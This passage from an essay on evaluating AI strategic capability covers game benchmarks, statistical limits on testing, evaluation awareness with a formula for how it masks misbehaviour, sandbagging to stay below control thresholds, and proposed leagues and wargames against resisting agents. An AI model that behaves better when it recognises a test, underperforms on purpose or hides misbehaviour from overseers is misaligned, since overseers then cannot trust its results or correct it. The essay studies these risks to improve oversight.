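Chess avoids this ceiling because programs can play each other. Other fields can avoid it by checking outcomes. For example, accident records can show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. But Manheim points out that these cars have to obey speed limits, so nobody knows whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds. A medical system might detect a cancer before it is visible, but to confirm this, somebody would have to go back and check whether the patient had developed visible cancer, perhaps a year later.

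Treatment recommendations are harder to evaluate than diagnoses, because doctors will reject a recommendation that looks bad and never find out whether it would have worked. The same could happen with the supplier's agent. If it proposes giving up a profitable customer for reasons its managers can't follow, they will probably overrule it and record the proposal as a mistake.

Small games also get around the ceiling, because a computer can sometimes calculate perfect play. Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of their 50 games and scored individual decisions in 24 of them. GPT-6 Astra's choice was as good as the best available one 99.1% of the time. Perfect play sometimes requires randomness, as it did for the fugitive at the three bridges. The researchers asked Astra the same question ten times at each point where randomness was required, and its answer varied at only 9% of those points.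 An opponent who knew this could win only about 0.02 chips a deal from Astra in these games, though predictability can lead to far larger losses in other contests.

Nobody can calculate perfect play for a company or a government. These institutions also face very few contests that could show which strategist is better. If an AI would win 55% of contests in which neither side starts with an advantage, a tester needs about 780 of them for an 80% chance of showing that it is better than its rival. If it would win 75%, about 30 are enough. Large companies don't fight 780 comparable takeover battles, and each battle differs in the applicable law, the timing and the people involved.

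A superhuman strategist could therefore go unrecognised for a long time, especially if its advantage was modest. With so few contests, an AI with ordinary skill could also win its first five by luck and get a reputation it didn't deserve.

### When the model knows it is a test

A test can also mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested, because this recognition, called evaluation awareness, can change how the model behaves. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate of evaluation awareness in a model's reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

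Newer models also mention being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 did so in roughly 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. The rates for different models aren't comparable, because they depend on how realistic the test is.

Models can often recognise a test when asked. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), models read transcripts and judged whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The leading models did well above chance, and four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81 on a standard scale, where 0.8 means that, given one transcript of each kind, a model rates the evaluation as more test-like 80% of the time. This doesn't prove that a model considers, without being asked, whether it is being tested while it works.

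To see how awareness can distort a result, suppose a model misbehaves at rate *b* when it doesn't know it is being tested and at rate *c* when it does. If it recognises a share *a* of tests, the testers will observe

$$\text{observed rate} = ac + (1-a)b$$

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it is unaware of being tested and 1% of the time when it is aware. If it is aware in 2% of tests, the testers will see a misbehavior rate of 9.8%. If it is aware in 20.6%, they will see 8.1% and may wrongly conclude that the model is safer. If it is aware in 90%, they will see 1.9%.

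The real values of *b* and *c* are disputed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews research in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. It also cites a study of open-weight reasoning models in which such changes had little or no effect on the answers. Models may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the published rates probably understate awareness.

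Training can make test results harder to interpret. When Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to scheme less, covert behaviour fell, but *The Evaluation Differential* notes that the models' awareness of their situation also rose. Some of the improvement may have come from models learning to recognise tests. The same paper says that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related "evaluation gap" but offers no method for deciding which safety claims still hold despite it.

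Overseers have already lost some information because of models' awareness of being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

The main worry in measuring strategic capability is that a model might deliberately do badly. Reaching a capability threshold can bring tighter controls, so an agent that wanted freedom would have a reason to stay just below it, whereas a model playing chess has no obvious reason to lose. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would catch more serious problems too. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection.

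### What a better test would look like

In a hypothetical year-long negotiation league, each entrant runs an identical imaginary supplier with £100,000 for staff, software and computing. Some entrants are AI agents, and the others are teams of top negotiators with AI tools. All bargain with the same group of professional buyers, who keep part of what they save. The buyers can compare notes between rounds and change their approach. A concession in March affects what buyers demand in June, and a supplier that runs out of money is eliminated.

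This design would meet all four requirements, and its result would be close to the quantity in the working definition.

Allen and McDonald recommend adding simulations in which models compete against people as well as each other. These would generate new markets with hidden names, so that no model could recall a solution. The Go research suggests also hiring a separate team solely to look for weaknesses in the AI's play. The league should then report the AI's worst result as well as its average, because a determined opponent would try to bring about the worst.

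Cost is the main obstacle. *Game Arena* (2026), an earlier paper about the Kaggle platform, used 900,000 hands to rank models at poker. Plomecka and colleagues spent about $1.4 million on model fees for their ten games, even though their system avoided 62% of the contests by scheduling fewer between models whose relative ranking was already clear. Human teams can't play on that scale. If each year-long contest cost £200,000, detecting a 75% win rate would take about £6 million, and detecting a 55% win rate would take about £156 million. A league could realistically detect only large advantages, but those are the ones overseers most need to know about.

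The league would measure an agent's skill against buyers. Measuring its skill against overseers would require a second exercise, in which a realistic organisation with logs, auditors and the power to change its own rules tries to keep control of an agent instructed to resist. The wargames that the Federation of American Scientists proposes for government could serve this purpose. The exercise would show what the agent can do but not whether it would choose to do it, and it would have to run in isolation from real systems.

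The supplier could start with a much cheaper trial. For a year, its managers could assign customers at random to the agent or to a human team using other AI tools, give both the same authority and a £100,000 cap on each contract, and compare profits and renewals. The customers would be real opponents, and the agent couldn't tell the test from its ordinary work because they would be the same. But the managers would learn little about how the agent would behave with more authority.
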